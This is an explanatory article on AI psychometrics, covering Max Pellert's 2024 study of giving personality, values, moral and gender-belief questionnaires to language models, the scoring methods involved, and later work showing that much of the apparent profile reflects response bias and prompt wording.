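# Max Pellert and AI psychometrics: measuring psychological profiles of language models

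## Max Pellert's proposal and the questionnaires it uses

AI psychometrics uses psychological tests and questionnaires, mostly ones that psychologists wrote for people, to describe artificial intelligence systems. Today it mainly studies large language models, which are programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and then complete, classify or generate text. Most tests of these models count how many problems a model gets right. Personality and values questionnaires have no right answers, so they instead give scores for characteristics such as agreeableness or respect for tradition. A model's set of scores is called its profile, and researchers can compare profiles across models.

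Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, argued for this kind of measurement and tried five questionnaires on a set of openly available models. Max Pellert, the lead author, is a cognitive scientist who came to the subject from studying emotions on social media. He took degrees in economics and cognitive science in Vienna. According to the CV on the University of Mannheim's *Max Pellert, Ph.D* page, he did a doctorate at the Complexity Science Hub and the Medical University of Vienna between 2017 and 2022, with a thesis on the digital traces of individual and collective emotional behaviour. In those years he and his colleagues estimated people's moods from what they wrote. *Collective Emotions during the COVID-19 Outbreak* (Metzler, Rimé and colleagues, 2022), which Pellert co-wrote, tracked emotional words in tweets from 18 countries over the first five weeks of the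 outbreaks and found an early surge of anxiety terms in every country.

Pellert held a research post at Sony's laboratory in Rome before becoming an assistant professor in Mannheim, where he was working when the 2024 paper appeared. He was then interim professor in Konstanz. According to his Complexity Science Hub profile, he is now a principal investigator in Spain, where he leads the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *AI Psychometrics and Complexity Science* research line. His co-authors on the 2024 paper contributed the survey expertise. Clemens Lechner is a psychologist at GESIS, a German social science institute, and Beatrice Rammstedt produced the German version of one of the five questionnaires.

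### How a questionnaire becomes a score

Psychometrics is the science of psychological measurement. It began with intelligence tests and later spread to personality, values and attitudes. Psychologists mostly measure these with inventories, which are questionnaires of many short items whose answers add up to a score for each trait.

The Big Five Inventory, for example, has 44 items, all completing the phrase "I see myself as someone who...", and the respondent rates each from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Eight of them measure extraversion. Agreeing with five of these, such as "is talkative" and "is full of energy", raises the extraversion score. Agreeing with the other three ("is reserved", "tends to be quiet" and "is sometimes shy, inhibited") lowers it. These three are reverse-keyed, so the scorer replaces each answer x with 6 − x before averaging all eight. If someone answers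 the five direct items 4, 4, 3, 3 and 5 and the three reverse-keyed ones 2, 2 and 4, the reversed answers become 4, 4 and 2. The total is 29, and the extraversion score is 29/8, or about 3.6. Some guides, among them the University of Salford's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)*, give only the sum. Sums work for comparing scores on one trait but are misleading across traits, because openness has ten items and extraversion eight.

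Reverse-keyed items also give some protection against response bias, the tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the item says. A respondent who strongly agrees with every item gets 3.5 for extraversion instead of 5. The protection is weaker for openness, where only two of the ten items are reverse-keyed, so the same respondent gets 4.2 and looks curious and imaginative.

A score is worth having only if it is reliable and valid. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats or rewords it. The simplest check is to give the inventory twice. John and Srivastava (1999), in *The Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, put the correlation between Big Five Inventory scores taken three months apart at .80 to .90. Another check looks at whether the items of one scale hang together, and its usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha:

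α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. Alpha is close to 1 when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. For the Big Five Inventory, it is typically between .75 and .90.

Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the characteristic it is supposed to measure. It is harder to establish because nobody can observe a trait such as extraversion directly. Psychologists therefore check whether the score agrees with other measures of the same trait, correlates only weakly with measures of different traits, and fits what acquaintances report. John and Srivastava gave three Big Five questionnaires to 462 Berkeley students. Scores on one of them, the Big Five Inventory, had an average correlation of .81 with scores on a list of 100 adjectives and .73 with scores on a 60-item questionnaire.

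All of this evidence comes from people. It applies to an inventory used with a particular population, and it does not carry over to a new kind of respondent just because the items are the same. Alpha also requires a sample of respondents who differ from one another, so it cannot be calculated from a single model that answers once.

### From intelligence tests to traits without right answers

The idea of testing programs the way we test people is about as old as AI research. Pellert and colleagues trace it to Thomas G. Evans, who in 1964 described a program that solved geometric analogy problems from a 1940s intelligence test battery. The reasoning was that a program had some claim to be intelligent if it could compete with people on part of a real intelligence test. In 1973 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, complained that experimental psychologists kept producing results that nobody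 put together. Of his three proposed remedies, he apparently preferred building a single program that could take a whole standard intelligence test.

Critics had already objected that such programs had only "cold" cognition, without emotion or the many motives behind human thought. Herbert Simon answered in 1963 with a theory in which emotions interrupt a running program and redirect it to other goals. This was a modest addition, and tests still measured abilities. When Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski named and defined "psychometric AI" in 2003, they asked for "solid performance on all established, validated tests of intelligence and mental ability". Their list included tests of creativity and mechanical skill, which are also abilities.

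The 2024 paper moves to noncognitive characteristics, which include personality, values, moral convictions and attitudes. Pellert and his coauthors think language models made this possible. Simon had to design an emotional mechanism and build it in, whereas a model trained on large amounts of human text produces human-sounding attitudes without anyone adding them. A program can fail an intelligence test but not a values questionnaire, so one can't tell from a strange score alone whether the model is strange or the measurement is bad.

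### The argument and its untested parts

People's writing is full of statements about what they value, believe and dislike. Pellert and colleagues argue that a model that learns to predict this writing will "inadvertently but inevitably" absorb patterns in those statements. Because models differ in their training texts and design, each should have its own psychological profile, somewhat as people do. That profile may affect what the model produces when it is used to sort résumés, flag toxic posts or run a chatbot. Inventories consist of sentences with verbal answers, so a language model can respond to them, and its responses should reveal its profile.

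Pellert and his colleagues prefer established inventories to questions that researchers write for a particular study. Earlier studies had asked models questions such as "Should I kill people?" and used simple yes and no templates for the answers. An established inventory comes with a scoring key, a theory of what its items have in common, and human scores for comparison.

The claim about training text is easy to accept, especially for the Big Five, because psychologists found those five traits by studying words. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 English terms for describing people. Later researchers shortened the list and analysed which descriptions go together in ratings, until five broad groups remained. A model trained on English should have learned many of the same associations. But this means a model may produce a neat profile simply because it links "talkative"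 with "outgoing", as English speakers do, and the profile might not predict how the model will behave in a conversation.

It is less obvious that a model trained on text by millions of authors ends up with a single profile, since it has learned to continue the prose of both kind and cruel people. Pellert and his coauthors leave this question open and propose ways to study it, such as training models on text from particular online communities or comparing otherwise identical models trained on regularly updated text. The word "inadvertently" also fits some models better than others. Pellert and his coauthors count text selection and later fine-tuning among the deliberate human influences on a model's traits, and developers of chat assistants shape tone and expressed values on purpose.

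Pellert and colleagues acknowledge that their demonstrations do not establish how a given trait influences a model's work on real tasks, which they say needs more research. They also call for continued checks of reliability and validity, citing a warning from a neighbouring field. One researcher had reported that language models matched schoolchildren on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, but another soon showed that the models failed after small changes to the tasks that left the principle intact.

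Pellert and his co-authors word the same points carefully. They write that models have psychological traits "metaphorically speaking" and that models exhibit "or, more precisely, mimic" these traits. They call models "mere prediction machines" and warn readers against anthropomorphising them, since a model's traits rest on language alone, while a person's are bound up with a body and a physical life. Near the end they state that several of their assumptions are untested. A reader can accept all of this and still find the project worthwhile, because its practical case requires the scores to be stable and informative about the model's outputs, whether or not the model has a mind.

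### The five inventories

| Inventory | What it measures in people | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory | Openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism | 44 items, 5-point agreement scale |
| Short Dark Tetrad | Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy, sadism | 28 items, 5-point agreement scale |
| Revised Portrait Values Questionnaire | 19 basic values, which combine into 10 broader ones | 57 items, 6-point similarity scale |
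| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity | 30 items in the usual version, 6-point scales of relevance and agreement |
| Gender/Sex Diversity Beliefs Scale | Five groups of beliefs about what gender and sex are | Statements to agree or disagree with |

The Big Five Inventory measures broad traits of ordinary personality. Neuroticism here means a tendency to be tense, moody and worried, and openness covers imagination, curiosity and an interest in art. The Short Dark Tetrad measures undesirable traits, with seven items each for manipulating others, excessive self-love, lack of empathy and enjoyment of hurting people. These traits are common and not necessarily signs of illness. People's scores spread around the middle of the scale, so a middling score is not worrying.

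Personality traits describe how someone tends to act, and values describe what someone finds important. The Revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, measures values indirectly. Each item describes a person, for example "It is important to her to care for nature", and respondents rate how similar that person is to them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Researchers infer the respondents' values from these ratings. Each of the 19 values has only three items, and some of the scales are not very reliable even among people. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* reports alphas from .59 for humility to .87 for care for nature. The questionnaire has a version with male pronouns and one with female pronouns to suit human respondents. Pellert and colleagues used both to test whether a model's scores depend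 on the pronoun, since the texts are otherwise identical.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has two parts with different response formats. In the first, people rate how relevant a consideration is to their moral judgments, such as "whether or not someone acted unfairly", from "not at all relevant" to "extremely relevant". In the second, they agree or disagree with statements like "I am proud of my country's history", which counts towards loyalty. Giving the questionnaire to a model therefore requires two sets of answer labels. Each foundation's score is the average of six items, from 0 to 5. *The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action* reports an alpha of .84 for purity but only .65 for fairness. A newer edition, the MFQ-2, has 36 items on a 5-point scale and divides fairness into equality and proportionality, so scores from the two editions are not interchangeable.

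The newest of the five questionnaires is the Gender/Sex Diversity Beliefs Scale, which Zach Schudson and Sari van Anders published in 2022. It has five factors. Affirmation measures whether respondents recognize that gender and sex are diverse, with items such as "Nonbinary gender identities are valid". Gender normativity is the belief that women should be feminine and men masculine, uniformity is the belief that people of one gender or sex resemble each other, and surgery is the belief that only an operation makes a transition real. The fifth factor concerns the role of upbringing. In people, every factor except upbringing correlates with how warmly they feel towards gender and sex minorities, so the scale can serve as an indirect measure of prejudice.

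### The public case for early monitoring

Pellert made the argument to a wider public in a University of Mannheim press release of 8 January 2024, *Study Shows that Language-Based AI Models Have Hidden Morals and Values* (2024). He gave hiring as an example, saying that employers increasingly use language models in application processes and that a prejudiced model will affect how they assess candidates. He wanted the analysis to start at once because it could be too late in five or ten years, when the prejudices that models reproduce "would become ingrained and be a damage to society".

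The release makes stronger claims than the paper. It opens by stating that models have morals and values "just like humans", a comparison the paper makes much more cautiously. As evidence of prejudice, the release says that the male version of the values questionnaire brought out achievement and the female version brought out security and tradition, but the paper describes the differences between the two versions as mostly small. Neither the release nor the paper reports a test in which a model with such a profile ranked job applicants, so the hiring example is a good reason to look for an effect but does not yet establish one.

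Other researchers took up the work, enough of them that Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) reviewed "LLM psychometrics" as a field of its own. According to the 2024 paper, the kind of monitoring Pellert wants requires unrestricted access to a fixed local copy of the model. When a company offers a model only through its own servers, it can change or filter the outputs without telling anyone, so a profile measured one month may not describe the model that screens applicants the next.

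## Putting a questionnaire to a model: procedure and results of the 2024 study

A language model produces probabilities for words or, after additional training, for labels, which a researcher has to convert into an answer on the questionnaire's response scale. Pellert and colleagues describe three ways to do this: masked-language prediction, next-word prediction and zero-shot classification. They consider all three viable and chose zero-shot classification for their demonstrations.

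### Three ways of getting an answer

Masked-language prediction works with models such as BERT, which was trained to predict hidden words in a text. The researcher turns an item into a sentence with a gap and compares the probabilities of several answer words. Caron and Srivastava (2022), in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, gave BERT a 50-item Big Five questionnaire this way. "I am the life of the party" became "I am ___ the life of the party", and BERT's answer was whichever of "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" and "always" had the highest probability, scored from 1 to 5. Caron and Srivastava dropped the original options, such as "slightly agree", because they differ in length. The replacements measure frequency rather than agreement, and they garble some items, as in "I never don't like to draw attention to myself". Caron and Srivastava also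 warn that a model may give an answer word a high probability just because the word is common in the training text.

Models in the GPT family predict the next word from the text before it, so they can't fill a gap in the middle of a sentence. Caron and Srivastava therefore put each of the five answer words into the sentence, computed the probability GPT-2 gave to each complete version, and took the most probable one. With chat models, most researchers put the item and the response scale into the prompt and read the reply. Because the reply may be a paragraph, some researchers write software to find the chosen option, and others tell the model to answer with a number only, according to the review *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (2024). In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, the researchers presented the 44 items of the Big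 Five Inventory one after another, repeated an item whenever the reply was not a valid number, and ran the whole test 20 times because the outputs vary.

Zero-shot classification means having a model choose among labels it was not trained on. Pellert and colleagues did this with natural language inference, in which a model takes a premise and a hypothesis and estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. To use such a model as a classifier, the researcher writes each label as a hypothesis. Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022), in *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, used a piece of text as the premise and "This post reflects a high level of openness" as the hypothesis. A high entailment probability means that the label fits. In a questionnaire, the item serves as the premise and each response option as a hypothesis.

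This method has practical advantages over the other two. The options can keep their original wording at any length, and the researcher gets a probability for every option instead of one reply. The same model also gives the same probabilities each time.

Pellert and colleagues left out GPT-3, GPT-4 and ChatGPT because generative models produce partly random outputs, and their answers can depend on the order of any examples in the prompt. The team also could not run these models on its own computers, so it could not prevent undocumented changes to them, and anyone repeating the study would have to pay for access to a possibly different model.

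The objection about randomness is weaker than the one about access, because it applies to text sampled from a model. Caron and Srivastava avoided sampling by reading sentence probabilities from GPT-2, which anyone can download. But the companies behind the best-known chat models did not allow this, so the 2024 study has no direct evidence about those models. The University of Mannheim press release opens with ChatGPT and the translation service DeepL as examples of stereotyping, although the study tested neither. The tested model closest to the GPT family was BART, an openly available model that combines elements of GPT and BERT.

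### From probabilities to a trait score

Pellert and colleagues present the model with one item at a time, together with the possible responses, and retrieve a probability for each response. They then combine the items into trait scores with the inventory's usual scoring rules. For the step in between, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LMLPA*, report that the team weighted the scores 1 to 5 by their probabilities. The result is an expected value:

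item score = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

The five probabilities have to add up to 1. If a classifier judges each option separately, they usually won't, so the researcher has to rescale them.

Here is an example with invented figures. For the item "is talkative", a model assigns probabilities of .05, .10, .20, .40 and .25 to the five options, which run from "disagree strongly" (1) to "agree strongly" (5). The item score is .05 + .20 + .60 + 1.60 + 1.25 = 3.70. For "is reserved", which is reverse-keyed, the same calculation gives 2.90, which is flipped to 6 − 2.90 = 3.10. If these two items were the whole extraversion scale, the trait score would be (3.70 + 3.10)/2 = 3.40. The real scale averages eight items in the same way.

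A person who leaned the way this model does on "is talkative" would probably have ticked 4. The expected value keeps more information than a tick because it also reflects the probability on the other options, but very different distributions can have the same expected value. A model scores 3.00 if it puts .20 on every option, all of its probability on the midpoint, or half each on "disagree strongly" and "agree strongly".

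Pellert and colleagues had not told the models that the response options form an order, so a model might well have given high probabilities to both ends of the scale at once. They saw no obvious sign of this in the distributions and took that as first, partial evidence of consistency. Anyone who reports a middling trait score obtained this way should publish the option probabilities with it, as Pellert and colleagues did in their replication materials, because a reader can't tell from the score alone whether the model favored a moderate answer or gave every option a similar probability.

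### A later version with rewritten items

Entailment is an odd tool for this purpose, because "I see myself as someone who is talkative" does not logically entail "agree strongly" or any other response option. No option is logically correct, so the measurement depends on to which options the inference model assigns higher probability.

Reuben, Slobodin and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment and manipulation of latent constructs in pre-trained language models*, kept the method but rewrote the items so that the premise and hypothesis fit together. They used short questionnaires for anxiety, depression and sense of coherence, which is the feeling that life is comprehensible, manageable and meaningful. One coherence item asks, "Has it happened that people whom you counted on disappointed you?" The premise became "People whom I counted on disappointed me", and the hypothesis was "It always happened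 to me", with seven variants that replaced "always" with other frequency expressions. The premise deliberately leaves the frequency open, because all competent models would give the same answer if it followed clearly from the premise. Reuben and colleagues reasoned that a pessimistic model, like a pessimistic person, would be more likely to infer "always" from a single bad experience.

They also replaced the key word with synonyms such as "failed" and opposites such as "helped", which exposed a problem with raw probabilities. The table gives some of the entailment scores that Reuben, Slobodin and colleagues (2024) reported for this item in the preprint.

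| Frequency in the hypothesis | "disappointed", raw | "helped", raw | "disappointed", normalised | "helped", normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rarely | .0066 | .0010 | .1242 | .1258 |
| often | .9438 | .9864 | .1245 | .1271 |
| very frequently | .6446 | .2928 | .1272 | .1220 |
| always | .4087 | .0029 | .1261 | .1204 |

The raw score for "often" is above .94 whether the premise says that the people one counted on disappointed or helped. A weighted average of these scores would therefore mostly reflect a preference for "often", which Reuben and colleagues attribute to how common the word is. The scores for "always" differ much more between the two premises, at .4087 and .0029.

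Their remedy is to normalise twice. First they compare the key words with one another at each frequency, so that "often" no longer gains from being popular with all of them. Then they normalise across the eight frequencies, so that the values for each key word add up to 1. The score for a question q is

score(q) = Σ P(l | s) × w_l / (number of key words × number of frequencies)

where P(l | s) is the normalised value of frequency l for key word s, w_l is the weight of that frequency, and the sum runs over all frequencies and over the key words that keep the item's original meaning. Opposites help with the normalisation but don't enter the sum.

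The method removes the advantage of common words, but the differences that remain are small. With eight frequencies, no preference would give each a value of .125, and the normalised values in the table all lie between .120 and .128. Reuben and colleagues then standardised the totals across the 88 models they tested, so a score shows how anxious a model's answers are relative to those of the other models, not in absolute terms.

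With 88 models, the researchers could also calculate Cronbach's alpha by treating each model as one respondent. It was between .71 and .92 for the three questionnaires. Models with high anxiety scores tended to have high depression scores (r = .765), and both were associated with a low sense of coherence, as in people.

### The effect of the inference training

BERT in its original form predicts hidden words and can't classify entailment. To turn it into an inference model, developers add an output layer and train the model on pairs of sentences that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. A questionnaire score from such a model could therefore reflect the base model's training text, the labelled pairs, or both. The source matters because Pellert's argument is about traits absorbed from large bodies of human writing.

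Reuben and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that inference training can itself change a model's profile. They trained the 100 most downloaded base models on a standard set of labelled pairs, kept the 74 that reached an accuracy above .7, and added 14 ready-made inference models. The training adjusted the base models' own weights along with the new layer, and it consistently lowered their anxiety and depression scores. Such training may also help explain why the English models in the 2024 study resemble one another, if they learned entailment from similar material, but nobody has tested this on those models.

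Reuben and colleagues also have evidence that training on other text affects the scores. They took seven inference models, trained them further on 200 gloomy sentences that another language model had written, and measured them again with their inference layers unchanged. The average depression score rose from −0.37 to 0.30, and sense of coherence fell from 0.30 to −0.51. Training on 280 sentences expressing a strong sense of coherence moved the scores the other way.

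Reuben and colleagues ran the same test with hate speech to see whether any unpleasant text would have the same effect. None of the changes was statistically significant, which they took as a sign that the scores measure more than negative sentiment. With only seven models, this is weak support. Sense of coherence fell from 0.81 to 0.16 after the hate speech, nearly as large a drop as after the gloomy sentences, and the change just missed significance (p = .060).

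A researcher could separate the two influences by freezing the base model and training only the new layer. Reuben and colleagues note that this makes a less accurate classifier. They didn't do it for their main results because a pilot study had shown no biases from training the whole model. Another check would be to train several inference versions of one base model on different labelled pairs and give them all the same questionnaire. If their profiles differed as much as those of unrelated models, the scores would be weak evidence about the base model. Until someone runs this check on the models in the 2024 study, its results are best read as profiles of inference classifiers.

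### Personality results

The six English models in the 2024 study had similar Big Five profiles, with about equally high agreeableness and extraversion and low neuroticism. DistilRoBERTa, a compressed relative of BERT, stood out for higher openness, and DistilBART for lower conscientiousness. Pellert and colleagues describe the overall profile as a relatively balanced and well-adapted personality. Caron and Srivastava's results were less favorable. Compared with about a million people who had taken the same questionnaire, BERT was at the 39th percentile for agreeableness and GPT-2 at the 25th. The two studies used different models, items and methods, so one can't tell which of these explains the difference in results.

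Three models also took the Big Five Inventory in German, and here the profiles diverged more. XLM-RoBERTa and GBERT scored high on openness, extraversion and conscientiousness, while the multilingual version of DeBERTa scored high only on conscientiousness. XLM-RoBERTa and multilingual DeBERTa had also answered in English. Both were more agreeable in English than in German, and DeBERTa was also more open and extraverted. Pellert and colleagues suggest that either the translation of the items or differences between the English and German training texts could cause such gaps. Whatever the cause, a model's English profile isn't a reliable guide to how it will treat German text.

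Most models scored between 2 and 3 on the five-point scale for the four dark traits. The main exceptions were DistilRoBERTa and BART, which scored high on narcissism. The absence of extreme scores is mildly reassuring at best, because a model that assigned nearly equal probabilities to all the answers would also score close to 3.

### Values and the effect of pronouns

Most models scored low on most of the ten values, assigning most of their probability to options near "not like me at all". Flat probabilities can't explain this, because they would give a score of 3.5 on the six-point scale. A general leaning towards the low options could, so the differences between values within one model are more informative than the overall level. DistilRoBERTa scored relatively high on hedonism and stimulation and, to a lesser extent, benevolence, while DeBERTa scored high on achievement. Multilingual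 DeBERTa's scores were nearly the same across all ten values, and BART's varied only slightly more, so these two models have little profile to interpret.

Pellert and colleagues see some indications of gender bias in the scores for the male and female versions, though most differences were small. The largest was in DeBERTa, whose achievement score was noticeably higher with "he" than with "she". They single out no other difference when discussing the two versions, and don't mention security or tradition, the values the press release links to women. It would have helped to test another trivial change of wording, to show how much the scores move when gender is not involved.

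### Moral foundations and beliefs about gender

Pellert and colleagues compared the models' scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with the average scores of politically moderate Americans. The models' answers tended to give more weight to authority, loyalty and purity, the foundations that conservatives usually stress. The team presents this as an initial observation for others to confirm or refute.

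This questionnaire is scored from 0 to 5, so a model that gave equal probability to every option would score 2.5 on every foundation. Wherever the human average is lower than that, the model would appear to care more about the foundation than people do, even though it had no preference. The option probabilities in the replication materials should show whether the models gave the higher options more probability.

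The results on gender were more uniform. All the models stressed the similarity of people of the same gender or sex and did little to affirm gender diversity. They tended to disagree with statements such as "There are many different gender identities people can have". Pellert and colleagues warn that the models may therefore not deal adequately with nontraditional aspects of gender and sex. They also ask whether accidentally filtering out text by and about sexual minorities from training collections affects such scores, and suggest giving the models related questionnaires to see whether the pattern recurs.

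### Chat models in 2026

Profiles of chat models measured in 2026 agree only partly with these results, and not always with each other. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 11 inventories in Russian to 22 models, most of them recent. Almost all scored high on neuroticism, whereas the 2024 models had scored low, and 12 of the 22 came out as introverts. Eighteen also had raised scores on a lie scale, which is meant to detect respondents who present themselves too favourably. Fedorinina and colleagues attribute this to training for safe and prosocial answers. Across repeated runs, scores on broad personality inventories stayed very stable, while those for anxiety and depression varied most. The psychologists Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff found nearly the opposite for neuroticism in a *Scientific Reports*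 study, summarised in Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*. They questioned seven mostly older chat models in German, ten times each, and the models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 human participants did. The two teams used different languages and mostly different models, and Fedorinina and colleagues told theirs to answer as a human being taking a questionnaire. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

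## Checking that the answers are consistent and not produced by the test format

In the 2024 study, Pellert and colleagues took the absence of two-peaked answer distributions as first evidence that their models answer consistently. This is weak evidence because it concerns one item at a time. A model can put most of its probability on mild agreement with both "is talkative" and "is reserved", so that each distribution has a single peak even though the answers contradict each other. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2023) found that models often affirmed being both introverted and extraverted.

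### A profile made from agreement alone

Suppose a model answers 4 to all 44 items of the Big Five Inventory. Its answers carry no information about personality, but the usual scoring still gives it higher scores on some traits than on others, because the share of reverse-keyed items varies by trait.

| Trait | Items | Reverse-keyed | Score if every answer is 4 | Score if every answer is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
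| Openness | 10 | 2 | 3.60 | 2.40 |
| Extraversion | 8 | 3 | 3.25 | 2.75 |
| Neuroticism | 8 | 3 | 3.25 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 9 | 4 | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Conscientiousness | 9 | 4 | 3.11 | 2.89 |

The general rule is

score = 3 + (a − 3) × (1 − 2p)

where a is the constant answer and p the share of reverse-keyed items. The bias cancels only if half the items are reverse-keyed. The rule also covers the 2024 scoring method, with a as the probability-weighted average, if a model gives the options the same probabilities for every item.

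A general tendency to agree with test items raises openness scores more than those of any other trait, which is a reason for caution about DistilRoBERTa's high openness in the 2024 study. That tendency can't explain the main personality result, however. Extraversion and neuroticism have the same share of reverse-keyed items, so a uniform tendency to agree would produce the same score on both, but the English models scored high on one and low on the other.

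The values and moral questionnaires have no reverse-keyed items, so they offer less protection against a model that gives the same answer throughout. Such a model gets that answer as its score on every value, which produces a flat profile much like multilingual DeBERTa's nearly flat one. Subtracting a model's average over all 57 items from each value score removes a uniform shift, but leaves almost nothing to interpret in a flat profile.

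A model that gives the same answer to every question on the moral questionnaire could appear to hold a political position. Moderate Americans give care and fairness more weight than loyalty, authority and purity, so a model whose constant answer falls between their scores for these two groups looks conservative. Nobody has shown that this happened in 2024, but the published moral scores alone can't rule it out. The results on gender are harder to explain this way, because the models tended to agree with statements about uniformity and disagree with statements affirming diversity.

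### Separating trait from bias in 56 models

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turned this reasoning into a test. David Garcia, the second author, supervised Pellert's doctorate. Their framework describes each answer x as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, and b is the response bias towards one end of the scale. The keying k is +1 for a direct item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, and ε is noise. The trait pushes answers to the two kinds of items in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction. If F is a respondent's average answer to the direct items and R the average unflipped answer to the reverse-keyed ones, then

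θ = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m

The model that always answers 4 has F = R = 4, so its trait estimate is the midpoint, 3, and its bias is +1. A respondent with F = 4 and R = 2 has a trait estimate of 4 and no bias.

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 instruction-tuned models a 300-item Big Five inventory, the IPIP-NEO-300, in which 40 to 60% of each trait's items are reverse-keyed. Of these, 46 were openly available models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were commercial, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The researchers presented each item in a fresh conversation and used answers from 20,993 people for comparison.

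People who agreed more with the direct neuroticism items agreed less with the reverse-keyed ones, with a correlation of −.82, but among the models the correlation was +.68. The share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + correlation)/2, which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five traits, it ranged from 9 to 16% in people and from 81 to 90% in models. Five models gave the same number for every item, but leaving them out did not change the sign of any correlation.

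The researchers then added 24 measures of risk preference, including questionnaires and choices between gambles. For gambles, the equivalent of reverse-keying is labeling the risky option A in some problems and B in others. Across all 29 measures, a higher share of reverse-keyed items almost perfectly predicted weaker correlations between the models' answers to different items (r = −.95, compared with −.41 in people). Measures with few or no reverse-keyed items had alphas of .85 to .96, which psychologists would normally consider very good. On balanced measures, the average correlation between items fell to about zero. A high alpha from an unbalanced questionnaire is therefore poor evidence that a model has the trait.

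This pattern held under ten ways of presenting the items and reading out the answers. The Big Five correlations also barely changed when the researchers removed reverse-keyed items containing a negation, so the models' known difficulty with negation did not explain the pattern.

Larger open models were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not significant for any trait. The commercial models had an average bias of 0.23 across the measures that had both kinds of items, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average human profile. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions. Meyer and colleagues queried them in April and May 2026, so later models may be even less biased.

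The percentages describe differences between models, so they leave out any trait that all models share. If every chat assistant were highly agreeable to the same degree, the trait share would be zero. Meyer and colleagues found that the models' trait estimates mostly clustered near the midpoint, which is evidence against such a shared trait in their sample. But half of the open models had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, so the finding is less secure for the best commercial systems.

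The cause of the bias is unclear. Some models leaned towards yes and others towards no, although training a model to please its users should make it say yes too often. The direction was fairly stable within one kind of questionnaire, so the bias isn't noise. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether models lack stable dispositions or merely need different tests.

Their sample did not include inference classifiers like those in the 2024 study. Anyone with that study's replication materials could calculate F, R and b for its models, since the Big Five Inventory has 16 reverse-keyed items. Anyone publishing a new profile should report the same figures.

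### Biases that reverse-keying does not remove

A respondent who wants to make a good impression agrees with "is helpful" and disagrees with "is cold". Reverse-keying can't detect this because the answers are consistent. In Meyer and colleagues' framework, the tendency counts as part of the trait. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) calls such idealised answers unsurprising in models fine-tuned to be helpful and inoffensive.

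Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, found signs of the same influence. They first examined whether the items of five Big Five inventories suit language models, and found that the original items did not reach an acceptable standard but that items adapted for models could. They then compared base models, which have not been trained as assistants, with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The results suggested that alignment training moves Big Five scores towards socially desirable traits.

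They then gave the best of the inventories to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models made up only 3% of the total variance in scores. Four of the five traits correlated with each other at .92 or more, so they were practically one trait, whereas people's answers separate into five. A general preference for flattering answers would produce this kind of overlap.

Zierahn and colleagues found that differences between models make up 3% of all the variation in the scores, while Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90% of the differences between models to bias. These results are compatible, and together they suggest that the Big Five distinguish models poorly and that much of the difference they do show comes from how models use the response scale.

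Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, looked for tendencies that run through many questionnaires. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and summarized each questionnaire by the main pattern in the models' answers. A single dimension explained 47.1% of the variance in these summaries. Models at one end of it were more likely to agree with statements about feelings, bodily sensations and inner life, and less likely to give socially desirable answers. When the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human, their answers differed less on many of the items that had separated them.

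Plisiecki and colleagues therefore think the dimension partly reflects how readily a model attributes experiences to itself. A model that denies having feelings will reject "I often feel sad" and may score as emotionally stable, even though it has only denied having emotions. This explanation is incomplete, since the item properties that human raters judged, including inner-life content and social desirability, explained only 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the dimension. The summaries also differ from ordinary trait scores, so the 47.1% does not apply directly to a published Big Five profile.

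### Changes to the prompt

Even a balanced questionnaire needs instructions and answer labels, and these also affect the result. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured their influence in 13 openly available models with up to 14 billion parameters. They asked the models to answer as each of five people, based on a description of that person. They used five versions, meant to be equivalent, of each description, task instruction, item and set of answer symbols, which gave 5⁴, or 625, prompts per person and item.

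On the Big Five Inventory, switching between two such prompts shifted a model's answer distribution by about 0.5 to 1 scale points on average. In most models, changing the task instruction or the answer symbols, such as 1 to 5 or A to E, had more influence than rewording the item or the description. Even among the 14-billion-parameter models, these supposedly irrelevant changes explained more of the variation for some items than the choice of person did.

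Schwager and colleagues point out that the descriptions may contain too little about personality to have a strong effect, and larger models may answer more consistently. Still, repeating one prompt many times can't reveal this problem, so a useful reliability check also has to vary the instructions and answer symbols.

### Serapio-García and the case for valid scores

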